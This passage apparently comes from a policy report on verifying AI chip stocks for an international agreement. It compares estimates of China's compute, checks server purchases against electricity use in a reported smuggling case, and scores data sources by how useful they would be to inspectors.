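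An error of 5 per cent therefore looks achievable for the world as a whole and for American companies, at least with Nvidia's own sales files. Outsiders working from revenue missed Nvidia's count of Blackwell chips by about 15 per cent. For China, 5 per cent of a stock of 1.8 million H100e is 90,000, and nothing in the public record is nearly that precise. Agencies may have secret sources that help, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that Washington secretly maintains a credible estimate.

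The precision an agreement needs depends on what it requires. Suppose a country must destroy 90 per cent of its chips and the inspectors' count misses 5 per cent of them. The country would keep a tenth of the chips the inspectors know about plus all of the missed ones, or 14.5 per cent of the original stock instead of 10. If it had to destroy 99 per cent, it would keep almost six times what was allowed. The same error would matter much less in a deal that only froze further growth.

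### Why CSIS counts four times as many chips in China

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses SemiAnalysis data to estimate that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. China would then have about a quarter of the two countries' combined stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5 per cent.

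Much of the difference comes from the unit, because CSIS counts physical chips and most of the chips in China are weak. The last column of the table below converts the three parts of the CSIS total into H100e.

| Part of the CSIS count | Chips | H100e per chip | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 0.32 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.79 |
| H20 and B20 | 1.9 million | about 0.15 | 0.29 |
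| Huawei Ascend | 1.9 million | 0.56 to 0.78 | 1.07 to 1.47 |
| Total | 4.6 million | | 1.6 to 2.5 |

The A800 and H800 compute as fast as the A100 and H100, because Nvidia mainly slowed the links between chips. The Huawei range is Epoch AI's interval for 2025 divided by its 800,000 chips. It is probably too high for the CSIS count, which includes the older and weaker Ascend 910B from 2024.

Even after conversion, the CSIS figure is well above 1.12 million, so the two sources also disagree about the number of chips. CSIS projected deliveries for 2024 and 2025 together and expected 1.9 million H20s and B20s, whereas Epoch AI's sales data show about 1.5 million H20s. A projection could easily miss the US licence requirement of April 2025, which cut off H20 sales. CSIS's figure of 1.9 million Huawei chips over two years would require either very large output in 2024 or more than 800,000 chips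 in 2025. One heading in the CSIS paper gives 4.8 million for China, but the paper's components add up to 4.6 million.

Neither figure includes smuggled chips or computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's figure is the better baseline because it uses recorded sales where they exist. Inspectors would still need a list by chip model, like the one CSIS gives.

### Comparing sales with electricity

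Investigators can also test sales records against the buildings that are supposed to house the chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networks,

power needed in megawatts = spending on servers and networks ÷ $26 million

US officials made this kind of comparison in a smuggling case. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that about $2.5 billion of Supermicro's AI servers went to OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the servers went to China instead. Officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space it would have needed. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running, so a project of that size would have been news.

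The formula gives 96 megawatts, which supports the officials' figure. Calculating from the price per installed chip gives a similar answer. At $43,400 per chip, $2.5 billion buys about 57,600 B200s, which would draw 120 megawatts. At $68,000, it buys about 36,800 B300s, which would draw 83 megawatts.

Nvidia disagreed that the order was suspicious. A spokesperson said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America and not a "red flag", and that Nvidia's servers were assets which helped startups raise money for data-centre space. Buyers do order servers before their buildings are ready. But $2.5 billion of idle servers would lose almost $10 million in value a week if they depreciated evenly over five years. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 CoreWeave was buying chips only about five weeks before installing them. Nvidia's reply explains why a startup might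 place a large order better than it explains why one would accept delivery with nowhere to put the servers.

The check works less well for smaller amounts. According to Epoch AI, the indictment values the servers shipped to China at at least $500 million and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. The lower figure corresponds to about 19 megawatts of power, which a few ordinary data centres could plausibly have supplied.

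Electricity bills can also reveal fraud that a comparison of labels with delivery notes would miss. In the same case, the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to peel labels off real servers and stick them on dummies. Dummy servers use no power, so a few months of electricity bills would have exposed them. Investigators could apply the same test where diverted chips are thought to end up. Engadget cites Bloomberg's finding that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres to house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. If those were H100s, they would need about 169 megawatts.

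### Scoring the sources

The scores below are rough judgements from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). Access means how easily a foreign inspector could read the source on the first day of an agreement.

| Source | Completeness | Granularity | Durability | Access | Best checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' accounts and the sales estimates built on them | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | supplies of memory and packaging |
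| Regional revenue tables | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | server makers' monthly revenue |
| Published trade statistics | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | the partner country's statistics |
| Individual customs entries | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | the seller's delivery records |
| Export licence files | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | the importing country's permits |
| Makers' sales, build and repair files | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | serial numbers read on site |
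| Owners' public disclosures | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Nvidia's remarks on its largest customers |
| Building permits and satellite images | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | the owner's purchases, converted into power |
| Operators' inventory logs | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | makers' files and a sample of machines |

The makers' files come closest to being both complete and detailed, but foreign inspectors cannot see them without the companies' cooperation. The public sources that cover the most chips have the least precise information about them.

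Comparing two sources is a useful check only if their information comes from different people. Hao Global's false statement to Lenovo about its customer, for example, would have passed from Lenovo's sales file into any export filing based on that file. A seller's invoice and the buyer's signed end-use statement have the same weakness, because the buyer supplies the information for both.

Epoch AI's datasets also draw on each other. The site catalogue often uses the ownership data to infer which chips a building holds, and the ownership data use the catalogue to estimate xAI's chips. Agreement between the two on xAI is therefore no evidence that either is right.

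Purchase and electricity records are the best pair to compare for large sites, because the utility that measures the power has no part in selling the servers. For a single chip, the only good pair is a serial number read from the running machine and the server maker's build record.
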